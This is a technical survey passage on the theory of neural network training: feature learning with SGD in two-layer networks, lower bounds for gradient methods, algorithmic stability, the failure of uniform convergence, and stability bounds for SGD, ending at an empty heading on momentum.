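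Glasgow (2023) proved in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that ordinary minibatch SGD reaches a test loss near zero with about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. The network is $f(\mathbf x)=\frac1p\sum_j a_j\sigma(\mathbf w_j\cdot\mathbf x)$, and both layers train together on the logistic loss, with a new batch at each step. The weights start small, with $|a_j|=\|\mathbf w_j\|$ and random signs for $a_j$.

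At first the output is so small that the loss is almost linear in it. Each unit then moves almost independently of the others, by an amount proportional to $a_j$ times the average of $y\,\mathbf x$ over the inputs for which it is on. Split an input into $\mathbf z$, its first two coordinates, and $\boldsymbol\xi$, the remaining ones. The inputs $\mathbf z+\boldsymbol\xi$ and $-\mathbf z+\boldsymbol\xi$ have the same label. If $\boldsymbol\xi$ decides whether the unit is on, the unit treats both alike, and their effects on the first two weights cancel. Only inputs for which $|\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf z|>|\mathbf w\cdot\boldsymbol\xi|$ have a net effect, and they make up a share of about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,|\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf z|/\|\mathbf w\|$. Averaging over the four possible values of $\mathbf z$ gives the change in the first two weights per step:

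$$\Delta \mathbf w_{1:2}\;\approx\;\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{a}{\|\mathbf w\|}\,\bigl(\mathbf w_{\text{differ}}-\mathbf w_{\text{agree}}\bigr).$$

Here $\mathbf w_{\text{differ}}$ is the part of the weight vector along $(1,-1)$ and $\mathbf w_{\text{agree}}$ is the part along $(1,1)$. A unit with a positive output weight turns towards inputs whose two coordinates differ, which have label $+1$, while a unit with a negative output weight turns towards inputs whose coordinates agree.

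The relevant part of each unit's weight vector grows exponentially, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.4$ per unit of training time. At a random start, it is about $1/\sqrt d$ of the vector's length. For $d=10{,}000$ it has to grow a hundredfold to match the rest, which takes a time of about 11.5, or 230 steps of size 0.05. For $d=10^8$ the time only doubles. The amount of data needed depends mostly on the batch size $B$, which has to be at least about $d$, because the useful part of the gradient is of order $1/\sqrt d$ relative to $|a|$ and averaging over $B$ examples leaves a random error of order $1/\sqrt B$ in each direction. In the kernel regime the weight vectors never change direction, so the relevant part stays at $1/\sqrt d$ of each unit.

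Once the relevant part dominates in some units, their output and hidden weights grow together, each speeding up the other's growth. These units soon outweigh the rest, so only a modest share of the units has to learn the right direction. SGD also balances the four groups of inputs, because the group with the smallest margin has the largest gradient.

Earlier guarantees for this problem were weaker. *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes* (Telgarsky, 2022) compares several of them for a target test error of $\varepsilon$. One is by Barak and co-workers, who take one large step on the hidden layer and then train only the output layer.

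| Result | Training | Width | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | SGD in the kernel regime | $d^8$ | $d^2/\varepsilon$ |
| Telgarsky | standard SGD | $d^2$ | $d^2/\varepsilon$ |
| Barak and co-workers | one step on the hidden layer, then the output layer | constant | $d^4/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Telgarsky | gradient flow; hidden weights can grow but not turn | $d^d$ | $d/\varepsilon$ |
| Glasgow | minibatch SGD on both layers | polylogarithmic in $d$ | $d$ times logarithms, for an error that vanishes as $d$ grows |

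Telgarsky's result for standard SGD shows that leaving the kernel regime does not by itself improve the guarantee. In that proof, the weights of a width-$m$ network can move a distance of order $\sqrt m$, compared with order 1 in the kernel regime, but the guarantee still requires $d^2$ examples, as it does for the kernel.

Two papers from 2026 change the data in Glasgow's problem. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) replaces the random signs with Gaussian inputs, many of which lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes. About $d$ examples are again enough, up to logarithmic factors, and with high probability the network correctly classifies inputs at a fixed distance from the boundary. But the bound on the test loss is of order $1/\sqrt{\log\log d}$, which, ignoring the constant, is still 0.62 for $d=10^6$.

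LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study data in which a third coordinate agrees with the label on a share $1-\lambda$ of inputs. The gradient along this coordinate is large from the start because it does not depend on the unit already pointing in the right direction. SGD therefore learns the third coordinate first, and fitting it then slows the learning of XOR. If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, then after about as many steps as XOR alone would take, the network is right on almost every input where the third coordinate agrees with the label and wrong on almost every input where it does not. Its error rate on the training distribution is only about $\lambda$, so a network can have low test loss without having learned the intended features.

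### Targets with a few hidden directions

XOR is a multi-index target, meaning that it depends on the input only through a few linear combinations of its coordinates. A single-index target, $\phi(\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf x)$, depends on only one. For Gaussian inputs, how hard a single-index target is for SGD to learn depends on its information exponent $k_\star$, the lowest degree above zero that appears when $\phi$ is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, the orthogonal polynomials of the Gaussian distribution. The target $z^3-3z$ is the degree-3 Hermite polynomial, so it has exponent 3, while $z^3=(z^3-3z)+3z$ has exponent 1 because of its linear term.

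When a unit's overlap with the hidden direction is $r$, the average gradient pulls it towards that direction with a strength of order $r^{k_\star-1}$. At a random start, $r$ is about $1/\sqrt d$. Over $T$ steps, the total pull grows in proportion to $T$ and the random noise in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so the pull exceeds the noise after about $d^{k_\star-1}$ steps. With one new example per step, this is also the number of examples needed.

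*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) cites this rate for plain online SGD and $d^{k_\star/2}$ for SGD on a smoothed loss. Leaving out constants, learning $z^3-3z$ in 100 dimensions takes 10,000 examples with plain SGD, 1,000 with a smoothed loss, and about a million with a kernel. The information limit is of order $d$, or 100. Algorithms that transform the labels or reuse batches can improve on the SGD rates.

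With several hidden directions, learning one can make the next easier. In the target $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, a unit that has found $x_1$ from the linear term can detect $x_2$ through the product $x_1x_2$ as easily as if $x_2$ appeared alone, and can then detect $x_3$ in the same way. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz studied such staircase targets in *The merged-staircase property* (2022) and *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023). They define the leap, $L$, as the largest jump in degree that remains once earlier directions are known. They conjecture that SGD needs about $d^{\max(L-1,1)}$ examples, while every method that is linear in fixed features needs about $d^D$ for a target of degree $D$. The staircase above has leap 1 and degree 3, so SGD would need about $d$ examples and a fixed-feature method about $d^3$. General proofs are still rare, and *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls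 Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) notes that whether several directions can be learned depends closely on how the target combines them.

All these advantages assume a particular distribution of inputs. In 2026, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro asked whether an algorithm can keep an advantage over fixed features when it must succeed on every distribution. In September, *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026) showed that a specialised algorithm can. In October, *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proved the same for a two-layer ReLU network trained with gradients.

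The targets in both papers are positive if at least one of $m$ conditions holds, and each condition requires certain bits in its own block of $m^2$ bits to have given values. Any fixed features that represent all these targets need dimension exponential in $m$. Barzilai's network learns them in time $e^{m^{2/3}}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The first training step uses only the signs of the gradient and makes some hidden units count the active bits in a particular set. SGD on the output layer then combines these counts. The network's design helps considerably, because each hidden unit receives only one block of the input, and these blocks match the target's.

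### Finite networks and their exact kernels

On real images, the fixed kernel does better than these theorems might suggest. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found an efficient way to compute the exact NTK of a convolutional network. The kernel of an 11-layer network with global average pooling classified 77% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, 10 points more than the best earlier fixed kernel. The corresponding finite networks, trained without batch normalisation or data augmentation, were only five to six points better. Approximating the kernel instead, with the gradients of a network of practical size, lowered accuracy by about five points even on the easier task of telling airplanes from cars.

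Most of the accuracy in this comparison comes from the architecture. The convolutional kernel learns no features, but it is about 25 points more accurate than Zhang and colleagues' fully connected network. Ghorbani and colleagues pointed out that the NTK of a fully connected network is limited because it is rotation-invariant. A convolutional kernel is not rotation-invariant, since its features already reflect the arrangement of the pixels.

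*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) found that kernels beat finite fully connected networks but lost to finite convolutional ones. Infinite Bayesian networks also have a fixed kernel, and *Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) attributed their much lower accuracy than finite networks to their inability to learn representations.

The tangent kernel can also move far from its starting point during training, as it did in Litman and Guo's experiment. A kernel-regime theorem does not describe such a run, but the movement alone does not show that the network gained anything, as Telgarsky's bound for XOR illustrates. Measuring the gain requires comparing test errors. On CIFAR-10 without the usual training aids, the gain was a few percentage points, not the factor of $d$ in the XOR theorems.

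### Targets that gradient descent cannot learn

Gradient methods fail to learn parities of many coordinates for nearly the same reason that kernels do. The gradient depends on the target through averages of the form $\mathbb E[f_\star(\mathbf x)g(\mathbf x)]$, where $g$ is a function determined by the current weights. By the inequality in the counting argument, the squares of these averages over all $\binom dk$ parities sum to at most the mean square of $g$. For $d=100$ and $k=10$, there are about $1.7\times10^{13}$ parities, so if $g$ has mean square 1, the typical average has magnitude below $3\times10^{-7}$. The gradients for different parities are therefore almost identical, and a little noise hides which parity is the target.

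This can be proved in the statistical-query model, where an algorithm sees no individual examples, only averages over the data distribution, each with a small error that an adversary may choose. No efficient algorithm in this model learns parities. Gaussian elimination learns them from noiseless examples in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from having access only to these averages, not from the data.

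The errors in real SGD come from random sampling rather than an adversary, so the theorem does not directly apply to it. Abbe and Sandon designed a highly artificial network that learns parities when SGD trains it. Barzilai and Shamir therefore prove limits for standard SGD in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026). Their hardest target is $\sin(\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf x)$ with Gaussian inputs and a vector $\mathbf u$ of length $\sqrt d$. They train a two-layer network on one new example per step, using the correlation loss, which rewards outputs with the same sign as the target.

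The loss stays exponentially close to its starting value for $e^{d^{1/3}}$ steps, even if the hidden units are sine functions and a single one could represent the target. The average gradient is so small that the weights follow something close to a random walk, and their overlap with $\mathbf u$ remains of order $1/\sqrt d$. The guarantee covers only about 22,000 steps for $d=1{,}000$, but more than $10^{43}$ for $d=10^6$.

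The same method shows that standard SGD needs at least about $d^{\max(k_\star-1,1)}$ examples to learn a target with information exponent $k_\star$. Previous proofs covered only modified versions of SGD or the statistical-query model. The result holds for two-layer networks without further assumptions, but for deeper networks it assumes that rare, very large gradients do not dominate training.

None of these limits on kernels or SGD relies on a cryptographic assumption. However, the claim that every efficient algorithm struggles with noisy parities is a conjecture. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) reports that the required computation is believed to be of order $d^{ck}$ for some constant $c$.

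### How the proofs change the training

Most feature-learning theorems assume a simplified form of training. Many assume that the hidden layer is trained before the output layer, often with a single gradient step on the hidden layer. As recently as 2026, *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* studied what a second step adds to the first. Other theorems assume that the weights stay on a sphere or that training uses the correlation loss. Braun and Imaizumi warn that layer-by-layer training differs from practice and may even fail to generalise.

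Glasgow's theorem avoids these changes, but like most of the others it assumes SGD uses new examples at every step, so the proof does not need to bound a generalisation gap. Du and colleagues asked about gradient descent that reuses the same $n$ examples until it fits them. In that setting the advantage of feature learning can disappear late in training, as it does with noisy labels in Montanari and Urbani's model.

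*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies gradient descent on a fixed training set. It predicts how much data a two-layer network needs before it begins to align with the hidden directions, which happens before training loss reaches zero. Glasgow explains why it is hard to prove that gradient descent on a fixed training set learns XOR from about $d$ examples. The standard approach would show that the gradient on the training set is close to the average gradient for all weights at once, but this takes order $d^2$ examples, as many as the kernel needs. A proof for about $d$ examples therefore has to use something specific to the weights that gradient descent visits.

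## Algorithmic stability and why it bounds the gap

A proof that relies on the weights gradient descent visits has to use some property of the algorithm, such as algorithmic stability. An algorithm is stable if changing any single training example has little effect on the model it produces. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes stability as probably the only widely used alternative to uniform convergence, which bounds the gap for every model in a class at once.

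### Definitions, from strict to lenient

Let $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ be the training set, where each $z_i$ is an input with its label, and let $A(S)$ be the weights that algorithm $A$ returns. Let $\ell(w;z)$ be the loss of weights $w$ on example $z$. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one example. Let $S^{(i)}$ be the neighbour of $S$ obtained by replacing $z_i$ with a fresh example $z_i'$ from the same distribution.

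- An algorithm has argument stability $\varepsilon_w$ if $\|A(S)-A(S')\|\le\varepsilon_w$ for all neighbouring $S$ and $S'$.
- It has uniform stability $\varepsilon$ if $|\ell(A(S);z)-\ell(A(S');z)|\le\varepsilon$ for all neighbouring $S$ and $S'$ and every example $z$.
- Its on-average stability is the size of $\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(A(S);z_i')-\ell(A(S^{(i)});z_i')\bigr]$, where the expectation runs over $S$ and the fresh examples.

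If the algorithm makes random choices, such as the starting weights of a network, each definition averages over them as well.

Uniform stability comes from Bousquet and Elisseeff's *Stability and Generalization* (2002), which defines it by removing a training example rather than replacing one. Replacing an example is the same as removing it and adding another, so it at most doubles the stability constant.

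Argument stability implies uniform stability whenever the loss changes by at most a constant $G$ per unit of distance between weight vectors, because then $\varepsilon\le G\,\varepsilon_w$. Hardt and colleagues use this argument for SGD. The converse fails because swapping two hidden units of a network moves the weights a long way but leaves the function unchanged.

Uniform stability implies on-average stability, since an average cannot exceed the worst case. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) places another notion of stability between them, which averages over training sets but takes the worst case over the replacement and the test point. According to the paper, computing uniform stability for a deep network is usually intractable, so researchers derive bounds on it from properties of the algorithm and the loss.

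The worst case can be much too strict. A deterministic classifier's error on any example is 0 or 1, so its uniform stability is also 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the classifier ignores its data. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this by using a loss that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the output grows from 0 to some threshold in the correct direction.

### The swapping proof

Suppose $A$ has uniform stability $\varepsilon$. Draw a training set $S$ and, independently, fresh examples $z_1',\dots,z_n'$ from the same distribution.

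The algorithm did not see $z_i'$ when it produced $A(S)$, so the loss on $z_i'$ is an unbiased estimate of the test loss:

$$\mathbb E[\text{test loss}]=\mathbb E\,\ell(A(S);z_i')\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The training loss is the average over $i$ of $\ell(A(S);z_i)$, and here the algorithm did see $z_i$. Now exchange the names of $z_i$ and $z_i'$. Both are independent draws from one distribution, so no expectation changes. The exchange turns $S$ into $S^{(i)}$ and $z_i$ into $z_i'$, which gives

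$$\mathbb E\,\ell(A(S);z_i)=\mathbb E\,\ell(A(S^{(i)});z_i').$$

Subtracting and averaging over $i$,

$$\mathbb E[\text{gap}]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(A(S);z_i')-\ell(A(S^{(i)});z_i')\bigr].$$

Each term compares two models on the same example $z_i'$, the first trained without it and the second trained with it. Because $S$ and $S^{(i)}$ are neighbours, the models' losses on $z_i'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so $|\mathbb E[\text{gap}]|\le\varepsilon$.

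The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, but it doesn't depend on the number of weights, the shape of the loss surface or the size of the model class.

The last displayed line shows that the expected gap equals the on-average stability, which is how Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) state the result in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*. This equality doesn't explain the gap until we bound the on-average stability from the way the algorithm works. Uniform and argument stability are harder for an algorithm to satisfy but easier to prove, because we can follow two training runs on neighbouring datasets and bound how far apart they drift.

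### Three toy learners

Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and each label is $+1$ with probability 0.9 and $-1$ with probability 0.1, regardless of the input. The loss is half the squared error. The best predictor returns 0.8 everywhere and has a test loss of 0.18. Three learners each receive 100 examples. The first always predicts 0. The second is a lookup table that returns the stored label for a training input and 0 for any other input. The third always predicts the mean of the training labels.

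| Learner | Uniform stability | Expected training loss | Expected test loss | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lookup table | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sample mean | 0.04 | 0.178 | 0.182 | 0.004 |

The constant predictor is perfectly stable and useless. Its training loss is an honest estimate of a bad test loss.

The lookup table reaches zero training loss and has the worst possible uniform stability. If the training example $(x,+1)$ becomes $(x,-1)$, the loss on $(x,+1)$ rises from 0 to 2, the largest value it can take here. The gap is 0.5 for every $n$, so more data does not reduce it.

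Whether the table seems stable depends on where the loss is measured. Replacing one entry leaves the table's predictions on almost every input unchanged, so it seems stable when tested on an unrelated fresh example. The swapping identity measures the loss on the replaced example itself, where it changes by 0.5 on average. Bousquet and Elisseeff's weaker notions of stability differ in the same way. Their hypothesis stability uses an unrelated test point, and the nearest-neighbour classifier has it at order $1/n$ even though it fits every training label, including noisy ones. To bound the gap between test and training loss, they need a different version that evaluates the loss at the changed training point.

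Replacing one label moves the sample mean by at most $2/n$, and the slope of the loss is at most 2, so the loss changes by at most $4/n$. The exact expected gap is the variance of the labels divided by $n$, or 0.0036, about eleven times smaller than this bound. Uniform stability overestimates the gap because it covers the worst case, where every training label is $+1$ and the test label is $-1$.

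Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in the weights with curvature at least $\lambda$ and slope at most $G$, the weights with the lowest training loss have uniform stability of at most $4G^2/(\lambda n)$. A penalty on large weights can supply the curvature. For kernel methods with penalty strength $\lambda$, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove stability of order $1/(\lambda n)$. With constants of order 1 and $n=10{,}000$, a penalty of $\lambda=0.01$ gives a bound of about 0.01, while $\lambda=1/n$ gives one of order 1. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the kernel method approaches interpolation and this bound becomes vacuous. Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that their method does not suit algorithms that minimise only the training loss.

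The test loss is the training loss plus the gap, so bounding it requires both a stability bound and a bound on the training loss. The constant predictor is stable but may fit the training data poorly, while the lookup table fits the training data without being stable. Convergence theorems bound the training loss for gradient descent on wide networks, so the remaining problem is to prove a stability bound for the same width, step size and number of steps.

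### Uniform convergence and its possible failure

A uniform convergence bound is a number $\varepsilon_{\text{unif}}$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set,

$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\bigl|\text{test loss}(h)-\text{training loss}(h)\bigr|\le\varepsilon_{\text{unif}},$$

where $\mathcal H$ is a class of models. The Rademacher bounds in the kernel regime have this form, with $\mathcal H$ the networks within a distance $B$ of the starting weights. For the class of all weight settings of a large network, the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues make such a bound vacuous. The usual remedy is to shrink $\mathcal H$ to the models that training actually produces.

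Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that this remedy can fail however far one shrinks the class. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, using SGD with batch size 1, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a wide margin. As the training set grew to $n$ examples, the test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$. But the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch a vector) grew in proportion to $n$. Two published bounds that depend on these norms therefore grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Even a bound proportional to the distance divided by $\sqrt n$ would fall no faster than $n^{-0.1}$.

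Then they built a linear classification problem in which uniform convergence provably fails. This version uses numbers chosen for convenience. Each input $\mathbf x$ has a signal part $y\mathbf u$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $\mathbf u$ is a fixed vector, and a noise part $\boldsymbol\xi$ with $D=1{,}000{,}000$ independent Gaussian coordinates of variance $1/D$. There are $n=1{,}000$ examples, and $\|\mathbf u\|^2=1/(2n)$. One gradient step from zero gives, up to scale, the weights $\sum_i y_i\mathbf x_i$, whose signal part is $n\mathbf u$ and whose noise part is $\sum_i y_i\boldsymbol\xi_i$.

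The margin of an example is the classifier's output times the label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The signal adds $n\|\mathbf u\|^2=0.5$ to every margin.

- On a fresh example, the noise parts are nearly orthogonal and add about $\pm\sqrt{n/D}=\pm0.03$. The margin is about 0.5, and the classifier is almost never wrong.
- On a training example, the weights contain that example's own noise, which adds $\|\boldsymbol\xi_i\|^2\approx1$. The margin is about 1.5.
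- On a training example with its noise reversed, the same term subtracts 1. The margin is about $-0.5$, and the classifier is wrong.

Let $S'$ be the training set $S$ with all its noise reversed. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $S'$ is exactly as likely a training set as $S$. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a small share of training sets, but it would have to fail on half of them to exclude one set from every pair $(S, S')$. It must therefore hold for both sets in some pair, and so for the classifier trained on $S$ when evaluated on $S'$. This classifier has an error rate near 0 on fresh data but 1 on $S'$, so $\varepsilon_{\text{unif}}$ is close to 1. That holds even if $\mathcal H$ contains only classifiers that the gradient step returns and that have almost no test error.

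The swapping identity works for this example. A fresh input has margin 0.5 if the classifier was trained without it and 1.5 if it was included in training. The classifier labels the input correctly in both cases, so the on-average stability of the error rate is practically zero. The classifier memorises the noise in each training example, but this does not change its decisions on real data.

*The other paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay on work by Nagarajan and Kolter, describes similar behaviour in a ReLU network. A two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units learned to tell apart points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got all of them wrong, because its decision boundary bulged around each training point far enough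 to enclose the nearby parts of both spheres.

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge limits to their result. Uniform convergence may still work for gradient descent with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, and the published bounds behaved better with larger batches. The argument also concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions, and the failure arises from a training error far above the test error. They show that several PAC-Bayes bounds, usually presented as one-sided, have the same problem. According to the essay, later attempts at truly one-sided bounds have had little practical success.

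### Learnability and stability

Stability is also arguably a more basic notion than uniform convergence. A problem is learnable if some algorithm's excess risk goes to zero as the data grow, at a rate that holds for every distribution. By a classical theorem, classification and regression problems are learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that this equivalence fails for more general losses.

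In their example, a model is a vector $\mathbf h$ of length at most 1, each training example reveals a random half of the coordinates, and the loss is the length of the revealed part of $\mathbf h$. The best model is $\mathbf h = 0$. With 10 examples and 1,024 coordinates, the chance that at least one coordinate stays hidden in every example is 63%. The unit vector along a hidden coordinate has a training loss of 0 and a test loss of $\tfrac12$. With infinitely many coordinates, some coordinate stays hidden for any number of examples, so uniform convergence fails and an algorithm that minimises the training loss can return a bad model. Adding a small penalty on $\|\mathbf h\|^2$ makes the minimiser stable, and if the penalty shrinks at the right rate as the number of examples grows, the test loss approaches the best possible.

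They prove that a problem is learnable if and only if some algorithm is uniformly stable and its training loss approaches the minimum as the data grow. Their version of uniform stability averages over which of the $n$ examples changes. For one direction, stability bounds the gap, and adding the optimisation error bounds the excess risk. For the other, they take any algorithm that learns and run it on only $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ examples. With 10,000 examples it uses 100, so 99% of possible replacements have no effect, and the new algorithm is stable. It still learns, though more slowly, and a further argument shows that its training loss must approach the minimum.

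This result is about learning problems and does not imply that every successful algorithm is stable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an algorithm that learns under every distribution but is not stable even on average. The swapping identity, however, applies to each algorithm separately. If gradient descent on a wide network reaches zero training loss and a low test loss, its gap is small, so it must be on-average stable.

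### From the average to a single training run

The swapping proof bounds the gap on average over training sets, but a practitioner has only one training set. Bousquet and Elisseeff gave the first bound that holds with high probability for any uniformly stable algorithm. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and $M$. Replacing one example changes the test loss by at most $\varepsilon$ and the training loss by at most $\varepsilon+M/n$, so the gap changes by at most $2\varepsilon+M/n$. If replacing any one of $n$ independent examples changes a function by at most $c$, then by McDiarmid's inequality the function is within order $c\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)}$ of its mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. For fixed $\delta$, the gap therefore deviates from its mean by at most order $\varepsilon\sqrt n+M/\sqrt n$.

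The term $M/\sqrt n$ is unavoidable because the training loss is an average over $n$ random examples, and even a constant predictor's training loss fluctuates by that much. The term $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ is far larger than the $\varepsilon$ in the average-case bound, and it does not shrink as $n$ grows if $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

Feldman and Vondrák removed the factor $\sqrt n$ in two papers, from 2018 and 2019. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019) reduced the remaining factor to a single $\log n$ in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, and asked whether it was necessary. In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* that it is not. The earlier proof divided the examples into groups at about $\log n$ different scales, while the new one bounds the whole sum at once.

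The last column gives each bound for $n=10^6$, $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n=0.001$, $M=1$ and 99% confidence, without constants.

| Result | Bound on the gap, up to constants | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | $(\varepsilon\sqrt n+M/\sqrt n)\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ | 2.1 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | $(\sqrt{\varepsilon M}+M/\sqrt n)\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ | 0.070 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | $\varepsilon\log n\,\log(n/\delta)+M\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ | 0.26 |
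| Bousquet and colleagues | $\varepsilon\log n\,\log(1/\delta)+M\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ | 0.066 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | $\varepsilon\log(1/\delta)+M\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ | 0.0068 |

Feldman and Vondrák's 2019 bound has the better dependence on $\varepsilon$, but if $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$, its logarithmic factors outweigh that advantage until $n$ is about $10^{10}$. The constants also matter. With the explicit constants that Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen give, their bound in this example is 0.60.

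The term $M/\sqrt n$ can disappear from bounds on excess risk, because fluctuations in the training loss affect the returned model and the best model in much the same way. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) proves the first high-probability bound from uniform stability that allows a rate of order $\log n/n$. The bound needs an extra condition that limits the variance of the excess loss in terms of its mean.

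*A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) constructed stable learners whose gap is of order $\varepsilon+M/\sqrt n$ with constant probability. Whether the factor $\log(1/\delta)$ on $\varepsilon$ was also necessary remained open until August 2026, when Dewasurendra's *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* showed that it is. For any $n$, $\varepsilon$ and $M$, the paper constructs a single learner whose gap matches the upper bound, up to a constant factor, for every failure probability $\delta$ down to one exponentially small in $n$.

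Each example has a very large number of random $\pm1$ features unrelated to the label. The learner gives a feature zero weight until its sum over the training set passes a high threshold, after which the weight grows with the excess. Each example shifts the weight by at most $\varepsilon$, so the learner is stable. With probability around $e^{-p}$ over the draw of the training set, some feature passes the threshold by enough to receive a weight of order $\varepsilon p$. That feature lowers the training loss by a similar amount but does not help on new data.

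Dewasurendra concludes that an analysis of an optimiser that first proves a value of $\varepsilon$ and then applies a general theorem cannot avoid the term $\varepsilon\log(1/\delta)$, and that a sharper guarantee has to use more information, such as the curvature of the loss or the algorithm's stability on the actual data distribution. At 99% confidence, though, $\log(1/\delta)$ is only 4.6, so for neural networks the size of $\varepsilon$ matters far more.

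## How stable gradient descent is

Hardt and colleagues bound the stability of SGD by comparing runs on two datasets that differ in one example and tracking the distance between the two weight vectors. Both runs start from the same weights and use the same random sequence of example indices, so they take identical steps until they sample the example that differs.

### How one step changes the distance

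Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between the two weight vectors after $t$ steps, and let $\alpha_t$ be the step size. The analysis assumes that the loss on any single example has slope at most $L$ (not the depth here) and is $\beta$-smooth, meaning that its curvature lies between $-\beta$ and $\beta$.

When the draw lands on a shared example, both runs apply the same update at different points. The expansiveness of the update is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance. In one dimension, with constant curvature $h$, a step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the distance by $|1-\alpha h|$, which gives a factor for each kind of loss:

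- $1+\alpha\beta$ for a non-convex loss, where $h$ can be as low as $-\beta$;
- at most 1 for a convex loss, where $h\ge 0$, if $\alpha\le 2/\beta$;
- at most $1-\alpha\gamma$ for a strongly convex loss, where $h\ge\gamma>0$, if $\alpha\le 1/\beta$. (This $\gamma$ is neither the margin nor the capacity of the kernel results.)

Hardt and colleagues prove the same factors in any number of dimensions.

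When the draw lands on the example that differs, the two runs follow unrelated gradients of length at most $L$, which adds at most $2\alpha_t L$ to the distance. A random draw does this with probability $1/n$. If $g_t$ is the expansiveness of step $t$, then

$$\mathbb E[\delta_{t+1}]\;\le\; g_t\,\mathbb E[\delta_t]+\frac{2\alpha_t L}{n}.$$

The loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so $L\,\mathbb E[\delta_T]$ bounds the uniform stability after $T$ steps.

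### Convex losses

For a convex loss $g_t=1$, so the distance only accumulates the small additions, and

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t .$$

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. With $n=50{,}000$ examples, $L=1$ and a constant step size of 0.1, one epoch is 50,000 steps, the step sizes sum to 5,000, and the bound is 0.2. After ten epochs it is 2, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. More data would not help, because at a constant step size the bound after one epoch is $2\alpha L^2$ for every $n$.

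Smaller steps do help. Hardt and colleagues show that averaging the weights over the run halves the bound, and they add it to a classical bound on the optimisation error of SGD. With the best constant step size, the excess risk is then at most

$$\frac{DL}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{n+2T}{T}},$$

where $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum of the training loss. For $D=L=1$ this is 0.0077 after one epoch, with a step of 0.0026, and 0.0065 after ten epochs, with a step of 0.0003. Many epochs do no harm to a convex problem as long as the steps shrink to match.

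For a strongly convex loss, each step also pulls the two runs together. The distance settles where the pull balances the additions, at $2L/(\gamma n)$, which gives a stability of at most

$$\frac{2L^2}{\gamma n}$$

however long training lasts. With $\gamma=0.01$ and the same $n$ and $L$, this is 0.004. The weights have to stay in a bounded region, because the slope of a strongly convex loss grows without limit.

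These two bounds are close to the best possible. In *Stability of SGD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021; not the Zhang of the random-label experiments) construct a smooth convex loss for which the stability is at least $\frac{L}{2n}\sum_t\alpha_t$, and a strongly convex loss for which the stability is at least $1/(16\gamma n)$.

For convex losses, full-batch gradient descent (GD) has the same stability bound per step as SGD. Chen and colleagues prove a bound of $2\alpha L^2T/n$ for a constant step size $\alpha\le1/\beta$. GD uses the changed example at every step, but with weight $1/n$, so the average addition to the bound per step is the same as for SGD.

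### Momentum and rounded weights

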